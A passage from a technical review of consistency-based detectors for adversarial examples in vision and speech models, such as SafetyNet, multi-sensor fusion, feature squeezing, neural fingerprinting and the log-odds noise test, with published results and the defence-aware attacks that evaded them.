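SafetyNet halved the share of fakes accepted under the defence-aware attack, to 16.3%. The network accepted the same share with no detector and no attack, so the attack cancelled out the detector's entire gain. The attack was probably weak, since it got only a third of fakes accepted even without the detector. Depth may be harder to exploit than colour, but a real forger could alter the picture as well as the depth map.

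### Fakes unlike those in training

Lu and colleagues write that attacks of an unfamiliar kind "generally fail", which can be checked against the figures in their table. A fake gets through if the network accepts it and the detector then misses it, so the pass rate is the product of those two rates. For the pairs with zero depth, the network accepted 23.5% and the detector missed 18.0% of those, so 4.2% got through.

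| Unfamiliar fake | Pairs tested | Accepted by network | Of these, missed by detector | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero depth | 1,449 | 23.5% | 18.0% | 4.2% |
| Shrunk and enlarged | 1,449 | 24.8% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Low-quality JPEG | 1,449 | 63.6% | 18.2% | 11.6% |
| *Sintel* | 54 | 72.4% | 38.6% | 27.9% |
| Middlebury | 30 | 76.0% | 52.2% | 39.7% |

The claim holds for the first two kinds and roughly for the third, but not for *Sintel* or Middlebury. Both samples are small (about 15 of 54 and 12 of 30 pairs passed), so the true rates could plausibly range from 18% to 41% for *Sintel* and from 25% to 58% for Middlebury. Even the low ends are well above the 9.7% for familiar fakes.

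These are also the two kinds in which the depth map is accurate. A film's 3D model produces both the frame and its depth, so they match exactly. Middlebury consists of photographs of real objects with carefully measured depth, and it is debatable whether they are fakes at all. A consistency check tests only whether a picture and its depth map agree, so it can detect little wrong with such pairs. A forger with a good 3D model can make the two agree even for a scene that never existed.

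The results on the shrunken pairs suggest that the network judged more than whether a picture matched its depth map. The shrunken pictures and depth maps still matched, though with less detail, but the network called three quarters of the pairs fake. It may have learned the fine texture of Kinect recordings. If so, it might also reject real scenes from other sensors. The experiment can't show whether it would, because the unfamiliar test set had no real scenes from other sensors labelled as real.

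### Depth maps from a single photograph

The assumption that a forger would struggle to produce a convincing depth map was more reasonable in 2017 than it is now. Estimating depth from one picture is ambiguous in principle, because a small room seen from nearby and a large one seen from further away can give the same image. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that early networks also failed on kinds of scene they had not been trained on, so one trained on indoor rooms was useless on roads. Newer models are trained on up to tens of millions of images and work on almost any picture.

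The model in *FoundationGeo* (2026) estimates depth on NYU, the source of SceneProof's real scenes, with an average error of 2.97%, or about nine centimetres at a distance of three metres. This figure is for relative depth, which does not give the overall scale, so a forger would still have to guess the size of the room. Single-image depth models are also improving quickly. In a comparison in *Depth Pro 2* (2026), the new model had an average rank of 3.4, compared with 10.8 for its 2025 predecessor.

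SceneProof's training fakes included estimated depth, but from an estimator much weaker than current ones, and there appears to be no published test of SceneProof against current estimators. The closest experiment is in *Detecting Generated-Depth Injection Attacks on RGB-D Place Authentication* (Kawachi and Matsuura, 2026). Their system confirms that a device is at a certain place by comparing what the device records with a view recorded there earlier. The attacker is somewhere else, but generates a depth map from a public photograph and substitutes it for the sensor's depth map in the device's software. In the main tests, the forged and genuine inputs shared the same picture, so only the depth could reveal the forgery.

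They measured detection by the AUC, the probability that a random forgery gets a more suspicious score than a random genuine input. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Against depth from three current estimators, their detector's AUC was between 0.997 and 0.999 when the attacker had only guessed the camera's focal length and the position of its optical centre. When the attacker knew the exact values, the AUC fell to between 0.54 and 0.61.

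The reason is a simple piece of geometry. The device turns each pixel into a point in space using its depth d, and the verifier projects that point back into the image to see whether it lands where it started. In one dimension, a pixel at position u becomes a point at distance d and sideways position d(u − c)/f, where f is the focal length and c the optical centre that the attacker assumes. With the verifier's own values f′ and c′, the point lands at

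$$u' = c' + f' \cdot \frac{d\,(u - c)/f}{d} = c' + \frac{f'}{f}(u - c).$$

The depth cancels out, so every point lands in the right place if the attacker's camera values are right, even when its depth is wrong. If the attacker's focal length is 2% too long, a pixel 200 pixels from the centre lands almost 4 pixels off, while rounding shifts genuine points by only about 0.4 pixels. The detector was near-perfect mostly because the attacker had guessed the camera values wrong.

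A version that used only statistics from each frame separately scored 0.52, hardly better than guessing, even against the attacker with the wrong camera values. This version is the closest to SceneProof, which checks one picture against one depth map, although SceneProof's network can compare the two in much more detail.

The earlier view of the place was more useful. If the depth is genuine, the matched points in both views should fit together after a rotation and shift, and generated depth leaves larger gaps. After retraining, the detector scored 0.70 and 0.82 against two of the estimators, even with exact camera values and matching rounding. In another test, Kawachi and Matsuura corrected the forged points using the true geometry of the scene. Detection collapsed only when they corrected every usable point, which a remote attacker cannot do.

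The original premise is weaker now because a forger can get plausible depth for almost any picture. A defender needs something else that the forger lacks, such as a trusted second view. Another option is to protect the hardware all the way from the sensor to the point where the software uses the depth. Kawachi and Matsuura note that this would block their attack completely, but that a tamper-proof sensor alone would not, because the forged depth enters after the sensor.

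### More sensors do not automatically help

Many systems use depth or another sensor to recognise objects, not to check for forgery. This might make them harder to fool, since the attacker has to overcome the evidence from the other sensor.

Zheng, Demetrio and colleagues (2023), in *Hardening RGB-D Object Recognition Systems against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, tested a recogniser that combines colour and depth. On clean images from a set of household objects, it was 95.0% accurate, compared with 88.7% for colour alone. Adding depth made little difference to security. Small changes to only the colours across the whole image reduced accuracy to zero. The combined system was also almost as vulnerable as an ordinary colour-only network to patches, which change only one part of the image and which an attacker could print as stickers.

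Altering only the depth required a larger perturbation budget. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a network learns a smoother function from depth, because the layers of their depth network resembled one another more than those of the colour network. That correlation doesn't establish the explanation, which remains a conjecture. Dropping colour isn't a solution, since depth alone gave only 40% accuracy on a second data set. Objects with nearly the same shape, such as a ball and an orange, are hard to tell apart by depth.

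They also built a detector, which rejects an input whose combined features lie too far from the average for the predicted class. It slowed the loss of accuracy under defence-aware attacks, but they set it to reject 10% of clean images, and large enough changes still defeated it. With a large patch, the features moved into the normal region of the wrong class. The detector does not check whether colour and depth agree, so an attacker who controls only the colours can still get past it.

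Adding a third source doesn't fix this either. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested systems with three sources and let the attacker alter one. On KITTI, a driving dataset, the sources were a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR (a laser scanner that measures distances) and a depth map computed from a pair of cameras. Ordinary fusion failed whichever source the attacker altered.

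When a model averages the scores from three sources, one source can outweigh the other two. Suppose each source gives a score of 4 in favour of a truck being there. If an attacker pushes one score down to −9, the average drops below zero and the model misses the truck, although the other two sources still show it clearly. Ordinary training doesn't limit how extreme one source's contribution can get.

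### Finding the odd one out

Yang and colleagues added a small network that looks at the features from all the sources and estimates which one, if any, doesn't fit. With three sources it gives four probabilities, one for each source being altered and one for none. The system also has four ways of combining the features, three that each leave out one source and one that uses them all. It weights them by these probabilities:

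$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{k+1} o_i \, e_i,$$

where k is the number of sources, oᵢ is the probability that source i is the altered one (or, for the last term, that none is), and eᵢ is the combination without source i. If the network is 95% sure that someone has altered the camera image, the combination without the camera gets 95% of the weight. During training, Yang and colleagues kept generating new attacks against the whole system, including the new network.

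The next table gives average precision for cars on KITTI, a score out of 100 that falls when the system misses cars or makes false detections. The attacks were defence-aware, with a budget of 16/256. "Best case" is a system that never receives the altered source.

| Altered source | Ordinary fusion | With odd-one-out network | Best case | Altered source identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5 | 90.6 | – | – |
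| Camera image | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 | 93.5% |
| LiDAR depth | 1.6 | 87.8 | 93.2 | 98.2% |
| Stereo depth | 3.6 | 89.8 | 92.8 | 98.0% |

This is a large improvement for a loss of about three points on clean data. The network wrongly flagged a source in 3.8% of clean cases. On a set of kitchen videos, where the sources were pictures, motion and sound, that false positive rate was 33.2%, and the network identified altered pictures only 73.4% of the time. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. The KITTI sources largely describe the same thing, but kitchen sounds give much less information about what the camera should see, so a consistency check has less to compare.

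The attacks used only ten steps of PGD, so a more determined attacker might do better. The method needs at least three sources to work as intended, because a disagreement between two shows that something is wrong but not which source to trust. Yang and colleagues digitally altered one source at a time and left attacks on several sources at once to future work. On a real road, a painted object could change both the camera image and the stereo depth map, since both come from cameras.

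### Objects that mislead every sensor

A second sensor helps only if the attacker cannot alter both readings consistently. It may hinder an attacker who can edit only one data stream, but often not one who can change the object itself, because every sensor measures the same object.

Face unlocking is a simple example, although it involves impersonation rather than a slight change to an input. *UiAs* (2026) tested attacks on twelve phone and tablet models from four manufacturers. Flat copies of the owner's face failed, but masks that reproduced both its appearance and its shape succeeded 64% of the time on average, ranging from 37% to 83% depending on the device.

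Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, set out to disprove the assumption that nobody can attack all of a self-driving car's sensors at once. A sticker changes what the camera records but not the shape that the LiDAR measures, and aiming a laser at the LiDAR had only been shown to work on the LiDAR. The researchers instead changed an object's shape, which affects both sensors. They took a 3D model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, simulated how it would appear to each sensor, and adjusted its surface step by step until neither the camera network nor the LiDAR network detected it.

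An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their results could have recovered it. Across 100 driving scenes for each combination of object and system, the attack worked at least 91% of the time, and always for cones and benches. It moved surface points by a little over three centimetres on average. Random dents of the same size worked only 8% of the time. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

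The physical tests were more limited. In a test with a real vehicle and a full-size printed cube, the LiDAR network detected the altered cube in 1 of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for a plain one, but this test didn't include a camera. Cao and colleagues tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, where the altered cone went undetected by both at 18 of 20 positions. They also had full knowledge of the networks they attacked, though a cone made for one system also evaded another at 17 of 20 positions.

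Comparing the two detection results would not have helped, because both networks reported a clear road. The laser still bounced off the cone, so the raw measurements showed that something was there. A check would have to compare those measurements with the networks' detection results.

*SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, describes later attacks that use objects to mislead camera, LiDAR and radar simultaneously. Hallyburton and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker may need to tamper with only the LiDAR. The attacker has to keep the two sensors' readings consistent only where they overlap, and a camera shows the direction of a car much better than its distance. By adding false laser points along the same line of sight, the attacker can make the car seem nearer or further away while the camera and the LiDAR still agree that it is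 there. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked against all eight perception systems tested, including some that combine the two sensors.

Li and colleagues also describe DejaVu, an attack on sensor timing. Delaying the LiDAR data by a single frame cut the accuracy of 3D detection by 88.5%, even though every reading was genuine, because the readings no longer came from the same moment.

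Researchers still often recommend combining sensors to defend against attacks on one of them. Khan and colleagues found such proposals in 16 of the 48 studies, but often without an experiment showing that the combination would stop the attack in question, let alone an attack designed against the combination. Li and colleagues describe a method, MMCert, that gives a mathematical guarantee for systems with several sources, but only up to a limit on how much the attacker changes.

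## Checking agreement between tasks, moments and altered copies

A system with only one camera or microphone can still compute two readings of the same input and check whether they agree. Two models can do different tasks on one image, a speech recogniser can transcribe part of a recording and then all of it, and a classifier can label both an image and an altered copy. The assumption is that an attacker tunes the input to spoil one reading, and that the other will then come out differently.

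### Boxes against outlines

Self-driving software often runs an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object. It may also run an instance segmentation model, which marks each object's exact pixels. Both produce a list of the objects in view, and Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, check whether the two lists agree.

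Two entries match if they have the same label and are in the same place. To test the second condition, the system divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area that they cover, and requires the result to exceed a limit such as 50%. If the object detector finds N_det objects, the segmentation model finds N_seg and m of them match, the two match rates are m/N_det and m/N_seg. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of these rates, which simplifies to

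$$C = \frac{2m}{N_{det} + N_{seg}}.$$

Suppose the object detector finds ten objects, the segmentation model finds eight, and seven match. The match rates are 70% and 87.5%, and the score is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the object detector report 40 objects, most of them imaginary, and only three match, the score drops to 6/48, or 0.13. The system flags any image whose score falls below a threshold.

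Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 street scenes from the BDD100k driving dataset. They attacked one model at a time, using 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16/255. Every pair had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999.

The check worked best on pairs of models with similar backbones (the part of a network that extracts features). Pairs with different backbones agreed less on clean images, which left a smaller drop in agreement to detect under attack. Attacks did carry over between models with similar backbones. An attack on one object detector cut its average precision from 30.2 to 0.18 and that of a segmentation model with the same backbone from 19.8 to 1.5. But the two models falsely detected different numbers and kinds of objects, so their lists hardly matched. The check can therefore work even when both models are wrong, as long as their errors differ.

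An attacker who knows this can try to make the mistakes coincide. Chen and colleagues tried two such attacks on a pair of models with different backbones. The first maximised the sum of both models' errors, and the second also rewarded similarity between the two models' candidate objects.

| Attack | Object detector's precision | Segmentation model's precision | Average consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
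| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the object detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, rewarding agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The AUC was 0.95 even when the attack put nearly all its weight on agreement. This is a good result against an attacker who knows about the defence, although Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure of agreement might make the attack stronger.

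All these attacks were meant to ruin the whole scene, but a real attacker may only want to hide one pedestrian, and a score for the whole image is poorly suited to finding one missing object in a busy street. Suppose both models normally find the same ten objects and the attacker makes both miss the same one. The remaining nine match, so the score is a perfect 1. Even if only the object detector misses the pedestrian, the score is 18/19, or 0.95, which is above the average for clean images.

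The check works better when little else is in view. In a road test, Chen and colleagues printed an altered stop sign that the object detector missed at 25 and 20 metres. The segmentation model still detected it, and the system logged an alarm. However, they had designed the sign to fool only the object detector.

### Edges in the image, the depth map and the labels

An earlier check, from *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations in Multi-Task Perception* (Klingner, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), compares outlines instead of objects. The network takes one image and produces an estimated depth map and a semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel a class such as "road" or "car". The edge of a parked car should appear as a jump in brightness in the image, a jump in distance in the depth map, and a change of class in the segmentation.

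The system extracts the edges from all three and compares each pair using structural similarity, which measures how closely the patterns in small patches match. It flags the image if at least two of the three similarity scores fall below their thresholds. Klingner and colleagues also trained the network to make the edges line up better on clean images. On the KITTI driving data, this training raised the detection rate for the fast gradient sign method from 70% to 97% at an attack strength of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale.

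They set the thresholds for a false positive rate of 5% and measured detection rates at several strengths, including for ordinary random noise:

| Data and disturbance | Strength 2 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, random noise | 12% | 49% | 96% | 100% |
| KITTI, fast gradient sign | 11% | 42% | 97% | 100% |
| KITTI, PGD | 5% | 31% | 71% | 96% |
| Cityscapes, random noise | 49% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
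| Cityscapes, fast gradient sign | 43% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cityscapes, PGD | 37% | 85% | 100% | 100% |

The system flagged random noise at least as often as PGD, so it seems to detect disturbed images in general, not just adversarial ones. That may be useful in a car, since noise also makes the network's outputs worse, but the system could also flag a grainy night-time picture as an attack. Detection is least reliable at low attack strengths. On KITTI, PGD at strength 4 already did a lot of damage, but the system caught it only 31% of the time.

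Klingner and colleagues also tested an attacker who tries to damage both outputs while keeping the edges aligned. The extra goal of aligning the edges barely changed the detection rate, which on KITTI at attack strength 8 was 74% without it and 77% with it. They suggest that the two goals conflict, and conclude that even an attacker with full knowledge cannot easily fool the system. Another possible explanation is that the attack was badly designed. Tramèr and colleagues consider it a warning sign when an attack adapted to a defence does no better than one that ignores it.

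An attacker may also have an easier way to evade the check, because it uses the places where the class changes but not which classes meet there. If an attacker got the network to label a whole pedestrian as a pole, every edge would stay where it was. The attacks in the study simply maximised the network's errors, so they don't show whether this would work.

Segmentation also allows a check with only one task. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (2018) compares a model's segmentations of separately selected patches of the same image, assuming that the attack is weaker when the model is given only a patch.

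### The start of a recording against the whole

A detector can also use the order of speech in time. *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency* (2018) describes a test that transcribes the first part of a recording on its own and compares the result with the start of the full transcript. The test measures the difference by word error rate, which is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the text.

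Suppose a person says "please turn the kitchen lights off now", and an attacker alters the recording so that the recogniser transcribes it as "open the garage door and the gate". The attacker tuned the alteration for the whole recording, so when the recogniser gets only the first half, it may return something closer to the original words, such as "please turn the kitchen". The test flags the recording because this doesn't match "open the garage door", the start of the full transcript. For an unaltered recording, the transcript of the first half should be nearly the same as the start of the full transcript.

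The original evaluation included three attacks designed to defeat the test, one of which was close to what Tramèr and colleagues would have chosen. That attack had a low success rate even though its distortion was unlimited. An attacker with no distortion limit can always succeed eventually, if only by drowning out the speech, so Tramèr and colleagues suspected a mistake in the attack.

Their own attack in 2020 minimised the sum of two errors: the difference between the full transcript and the attacker's chosen phrase, and the difference between the transcript of the first part and the start of that phrase. It was important to use the chosen phrase in both terms. If the attack had instead pushed the first part's transcript towards the current full transcript, the two goals would have conflicted until the full transcript was right.

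The attack targeted the hardest version of the test, which picks a random cut-off point between 20% and 80% of the recording. It altered each recording to pass at 25%, 50% and 75% simultaneously, and the recordings then passed at points in between as well. Every altered recording produced the chosen phrase and went undetected. Evading the test raised the median distortion, measured as the largest change to any sample of the sound, by about 12%, from 41 to 46 on a 16-bit scale of 65,536 values. The larger figure is still less than a thousandth of the range.

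### An image against a simplified copy

*Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) introduced the method of that name, which runs a classifier on an image and on simplified copies of it. Simplifying should barely affect the prediction for a clean image, but it may remove an attacker's carefully chosen changes.

Xu and colleagues used two types of simplification. Reducing the colour depth rounds each pixel value to fewer levels, for example 32 instead of 256, which removes small changes spread over many pixels. Smoothing replaces each pixel with a value based on its neighbours or on similar patches elsewhere in the image. Smoothing is better at removing large changes to a few pixels, which look like specks.

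The score is the sum of the differences between the class probabilities for the original and the copy:

$$s = \sum_k |p_k(x) - p_k(x_{squeezed})|.$$

The score ranges from 0, when the predictions are identical, to 2, when the classifier is certain of a different class each time. If "dog" falls from 90% to 20% and "cat" rises from 10% to 80%, the score is 1.4. The detector takes the highest score over all the copies, because the defender can't know in advance which simplification will undo an attack. On CIFAR-10 the threshold was 1.14, so the detector would flag the image in this example.

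When attackers did not know about the detector, it caught 98% of successful adversarial inputs on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 4%, 5% and 8%. When the false positive rate was lowered to 1.3%, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 62%. Detection rates also varied widely between attacks. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught at least 98% of Carlini-Wagner inputs but only 21% of fast gradient sign inputs. Xu and colleagues suspect that the fast gradient sign attack, though cruder, is harder to detect because it makes larger changes, which the simplification does not remove.

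Xu and colleagues tested the detector against a defence-aware attack that He and colleagues had developed for an earlier version. The attack adds the detector's score to the quantity that the Carlini-Wagner attack minimises. Against the earlier version, it had succeeded every time on MNIST, with similar results on CIFAR-10. The new MNIST detector had a much lower threshold of 0.0029, so even a shift of 0.15 percentage points from one class to another would trigger it. The attack now succeeded 68% of the time when any wrong class counted as success, though it could change pixels without limit and often produced unrecognisable images. When Xu and colleagues limited the change to each pixel to 30% of the brightness range, success fell to 1%.

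That last figure probably depends heavily on the use of MNIST. One of the two simplifications turned every pixel black or white, with the cutoff halfway. Most pixels in MNIST are already close to black or white, so a 30% change can't push them across the cutoff. Pixel values in colour photographs aren't clustered this way, and Xu and colleagues did not run the defence-aware attack on them. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) found that making existing attacks stronger was enough to get past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

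Xu and colleagues also tried a random cutoff, so that the attacker could not know which copy the detector would use. The attacker responded by looking for images that would pass at three different cutoffs. The table gives success rates on MNIST with no limit on the changes.

| Cutoff | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Random | 17% | 16% | 8% |
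| Random, attacker prepares for three cutoffs | 47% | 35% | 29% |

Randomizing the cutoff greatly reduced the success of an attacker who ignored the randomness. An attacker who prepared for only three cutoffs regained much of that success, but had to make larger changes to the image. For the least likely class, the prepared attacker did slightly better than the original attacker had done against a fixed cutoff.

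The sensitivity inconsistency detector (Tian and colleagues, 2021) compares the classifier with a second network that has the same structure plus an extra layer in front. This layer uses wavelets to break the image into coarse and fine detail and reweights them, which slightly moves the decision boundaries. Tian and colleagues conjectured that adversarial inputs tend to lie near strongly curved parts of a boundary, where a small shift changes the label, while clean images lie further away. The detector therefore subtracts one network's class probabilities from the other's and flags the input if the difference is large. They reported an AUC of at least 0.95 for every attack they tried. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues later defeated the detector in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021).

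### Secret directions built into the network

Random cutoffs hide which altered copy the defender will use. *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting* (Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) goes further by training the network to respond to secret alterations in a set way. Tests that add random noise to an ordinary network rely on however it happens to respond.

The defender first picks N random patterns, Δx₁ to Δx_N, each too faint to see. On CIFAR-10, the 30 patterns changed each pixel by at most 0.3% of the brightness range, which is less than one step in an 8-bit image. For each pattern i and class j, the defender also chooses how the network's scores should change when the pattern is added to an image of that class, Δy_{i,j}. For example, the correct class's score could fall by 0.75 and every other score rise by 0.25. The defender then trains the network to produce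 these changes around real images, as well as to label the images correctly.

To test a new image, the system adds each pattern in turn and measures how far the responses are from the chosen ones:

$$D_j(x) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left\| u(x + \Delta x_i) - u(x) - \Delta y_{i,j} \right\|,$$

where u(x) is the list of logits, rescaled to a length of one. It accepts the image if D_j is below a threshold for at least one class j. In a small two-dimensional experiment, training produced pockets around the real data in which the responses were right. An adversarial input that lands outside these pockets gives the wrong responses.

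Dathathri and colleagues worked out exactly what such a test can detect for a linear classifier. Suppose all the clean images of one class lie between 2 and 5 units from the decision boundary. Moving one of them 2 units towards the boundary should not change its label, but moving it 5 units should. An input only 1 unit from the boundary fails the first check, and one 7 units away fails the second. But an adversarial input 3 units away passes both, even if it is otherwise nothing like a clean image. They suggest also checking an input's distance to the nearest known image of that class.

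The method detected attacks reliably as long as the fingerprints stayed secret. Against five standard attacks, the AUC was at least 0.997 on MNIST and 0.988 on CIFAR-10, with no loss of accuracy on clean images. A stronger attacker knew the network's weights and how the defender had drawn the fingerprints, but not their values. This attacker drew new fingerprints at every step and looked for an image that would pass on average. In a test on 100 images, the AUC against this attacker was 1.00. It fell to 0.9985 when the attacker also knew the chosen responses but not the patterns.

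Keeping the fingerprints secret helps because an image that passes with one set may fail with another. With 30 patterns and ten classes, even a simplified system in which every chosen response was "up" or "down" would have at least 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. That is too many to guess, but an attacker may have better methods. To test whether an attacker could get past the system by submitting images, Dathathri and colleagues tried a large random sample of altered images, and none passed. A search that uses the system's outputs to choose its next attempt, like the one Hashemi and colleagues used against SafetyNet, would be a harder test.

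The fingerprints can stay private on a company's server, but an attacker may be able to read them from the memory of a phone or car. An early version of the work, *Detecting Adversarial Examples via Neural Fingerprinting* (March 2018), gives this as the reason for testing an attacker who knows everything. It reports an AUC of 0.988 even when this attacker added the fingerprint error to the Carlini-Wagner attack.

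Dathathri and colleagues later overturned this result themselves. They noticed that the two errors rose and fell during the search, with progress on one undoing progress on the other. Their new attack continuously adjusts how much weight each gets. If Δ is the amount by which the altered image's fingerprint error exceeds that of the clean image, the attack multiplies the fingerprint error by 10^Δ and the term for causing a wrong label by 10^−Δ. The two terms count equally when Δ is 0, but when Δ is 1 the fingerprint error gets a hundred times the weight of the other term, so the search concentrates on passing the test again. With 50,000 steps and a budget of about 8/255, this attack reduced the AUC to about 0.5, no better than guessing.

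Neural fingerprinting therefore depends on keeping the fingerprints secret, as encryption depends on keeping the key secret. A company can quickly replace a stolen key, but replacing fingerprints means retraining the network. *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) describes a separate detector that uses many random readouts of a network's inner layers. The paper explains that an attacker could add a single known readout to the goals of the attack, or use trial and error to find images that pass it.

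### Why one input can mislead both readings

In all of the checks above, both readings come from the same file, so an attacker has only one thing to alter and can often calculate how each change will affect both readings. With separate sensors, the attacker would at least have to affect two measurements. In many of the checks, both readings also come from the same model. The speech test and feature squeezing run one model twice, and the depth and segmentation outputs of Klingner and colleagues come from the same internal features.

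Using separate models doesn't solve the problem, as Tramèr and colleagues found when they attacked classifiers that combine several networks. One system took a majority vote among three networks that stored their numbers with different precision. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the networks' class probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, reducing accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of about 8/255. Another system trained its networks to disagree about the less likely classes, and its designers had reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. Accuracy fell to 10% with more and larger PGD steps, and to zero after repeated attempts and a second type of attack. A consistency check is somewhat harder to evade because the wrong answers also have to agree, but the attacker can add agreement as another goal.

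The difficulty this extra goal adds for the attacker varies. Evading the speech test required 12% more distortion, while evading neural fingerprinting required a long search within the usual budget. Matching boxes and outlines may be harder, because the attacker has to coordinate the number, positions and labels of many objects. That is the best argument for comparing detailed outputs instead of single labels. But only Chen and colleagues appear to have attacked that check so far, and neural fingerprinting also seemed to withstand a fully informed attacker until its designers found a better way to balance the two goals.

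## The noise test on log-odds

Unlike neural fingerprinting, which trains a network to respond to small alterations in a set way, the noise test that Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann published in 2019 doesn't change the network. The defender adds random noise to an input many times and measures the average drop in the predicted class's score relative to each other class. Noise should weaken the prediction for a clean image only slightly. For an adversarial image, Roth and colleagues expected noise to undo part of the attacker's change, raising the true class's score relative to that of the predicted class.

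Earlier defences added noise to every input in the hope that the classifier would return to the original label. According to Roth and colleagues, recovering enough labels with plain random noise usually lowers accuracy too much. When they added noise to adversarial images, the probability of the true class rose faster than that of any other class but never became the highest, so the label stayed wrong even though the log-odds partly recovered.

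The test needs only the logits, so the defender doesn't have to retrain the classifier or read its inner layers. Class probabilities would work equally well, because the log-odds of z against y are the logarithm of the ratio of z's probability to y's.

### From noisy copies to a score

Let y be the predicted class, z a rival class and η a random noise pattern. The noise changes the log-odds of z against y by

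$$g_{y,z}(x, \eta) = f_{y,z}(x + \eta) - f_{y,z}(x).$$

A positive value means that z has become more likely relative to y. Some increase is normal even for clean images, because noise makes most predictions less certain. The size of the normal increase depends on the pair of classes. A network may shift more easily between two classes it often confuses, so a change that is ordinary for one pair can be suspicious for another.

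The defender therefore measures what is normal for each pair. The defender adds M noise patterns, η₁ to η_M, to each of N clean training images of class y, x₁ to x_N, and computes the mean change and its spread:

$$\mu_{y,z} = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} g_{y,z}(x_i,\eta_j), \qquad \sigma_{y,z} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left(g_{y,z}(x_i,\eta_j) - \mu_{y,z}\right)^2}.$$

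Cat against dog and dog against cat count as separate pairs, so CIFAR-10's ten classes give 90 pairs and ImageNet's thousand classes give 999,000.

For a new input, the score of each rival class is the average change after standardising:

$$\bar{g}_{y,z}(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{g_{y,z}(x,\eta_j) - \mu_{y,z}}{\sigma_{y,z}}.$$

Each pair also has a threshold, τ. The test flags the input if at least one rival reaches its threshold, which Roth and colleagues write as

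$$\max_{z \neq y}\left\{\bar{g}_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\right\} \geq 0.$$

The spread σ includes variation between images and variation between noise patterns on the same image. Averaging over many patterns removes most of the variation between patterns, so the standard deviation of clean scores is somewhat less than 1. This is a good reason to choose the thresholds from data.

Roth and colleagues used uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli noise at several strengths. For each combination of type and strength, they drew 256 noise patterns and ran the test separately, then took a majority vote of the results.

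### A worked example

Suppose a classifier gives an image the logits 9 for "dog", 6 for "cat" and 1 for "ship". Over noisy copies of the image, the logits average 7.2, 6.4 and 0.9. These logits are invented, as are the clean means, spreads and thresholds in the table.

| | Cat against dog | Ship against dog |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds without noise | −3.0 | −8.0 |
| Average log-odds with noise | −0.8 | −6.3 |
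| Change | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Mean change for clean images | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Spread for clean images | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Score | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Threshold | 2.6 | 2.5 |

For cat, the score is (2.2 − 0.3)/0.5 = 3.8, which is above the threshold, so the test flags the image. For ship, it is (1.7 − 0.8)/0.9 = 1.0, well below the threshold. The two raw changes are fairly close, but 1.7 is within the normal range for dog and ship, while 2.2 is far outside it for dog and cat. Dog's average logit with noise is still higher than cat's, 7.2 to 6.4, so a defender who looked only at the class with the highest average logit would not have noticed anything wrong.

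Tramèr and colleagues split the change into two parts to show which inputs score high. The first is the predicted class's lead without noise, here 3.0, and the second is the average log-odds with noise, here −0.8, which add up to 2.2. PGD inputs have an unusually large lead. Carlini-Wagner inputs at low κ have a tiny lead, but noise raises the second part. If dog led cat by 0.2 without noise and cat led by 1.5 on average with noise, the change would be 1.7. The sum can therefore detect both attacks that make the model very confident in the wrong class and attacks that barely succeed.

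### Guessing the true class

A flagged image still needs a label unless the system rejects it or passes it to a person. Because the true class should gain the most from noise, the test can also suggest one. The simple correction rule picks the class that exceeds its threshold by the most:

$$G(x) = \arg\max_{z}\left\{\bar{g}_{y,z}(x) - \tau_{y,z}\right\}.$$

The comparison includes the predicted class, with a value of zero. In the example, cat gets 3.8 − 2.6 = 1.2, dog gets 0 and ship gets 1.0 − 2.5 = −1.5, so the corrected label is cat. If every other class had been below its threshold, dog would have had the highest value and the label would have stayed the same.

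This rule can go wrong when several rival classes exceed their thresholds by similar amounts. Roth and colleagues obtained better labels by training a small logistic regression classifier for each predicted class. CIFAR-10 has ten of these correctors, and each uses the nine rival scores to choose a class. When the network classifies an image as a dog, the dog corrector chooses the new label. It can learn the typical pattern of scores for cat images altered to be classified as dogs.

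### Which parts need adversarial images

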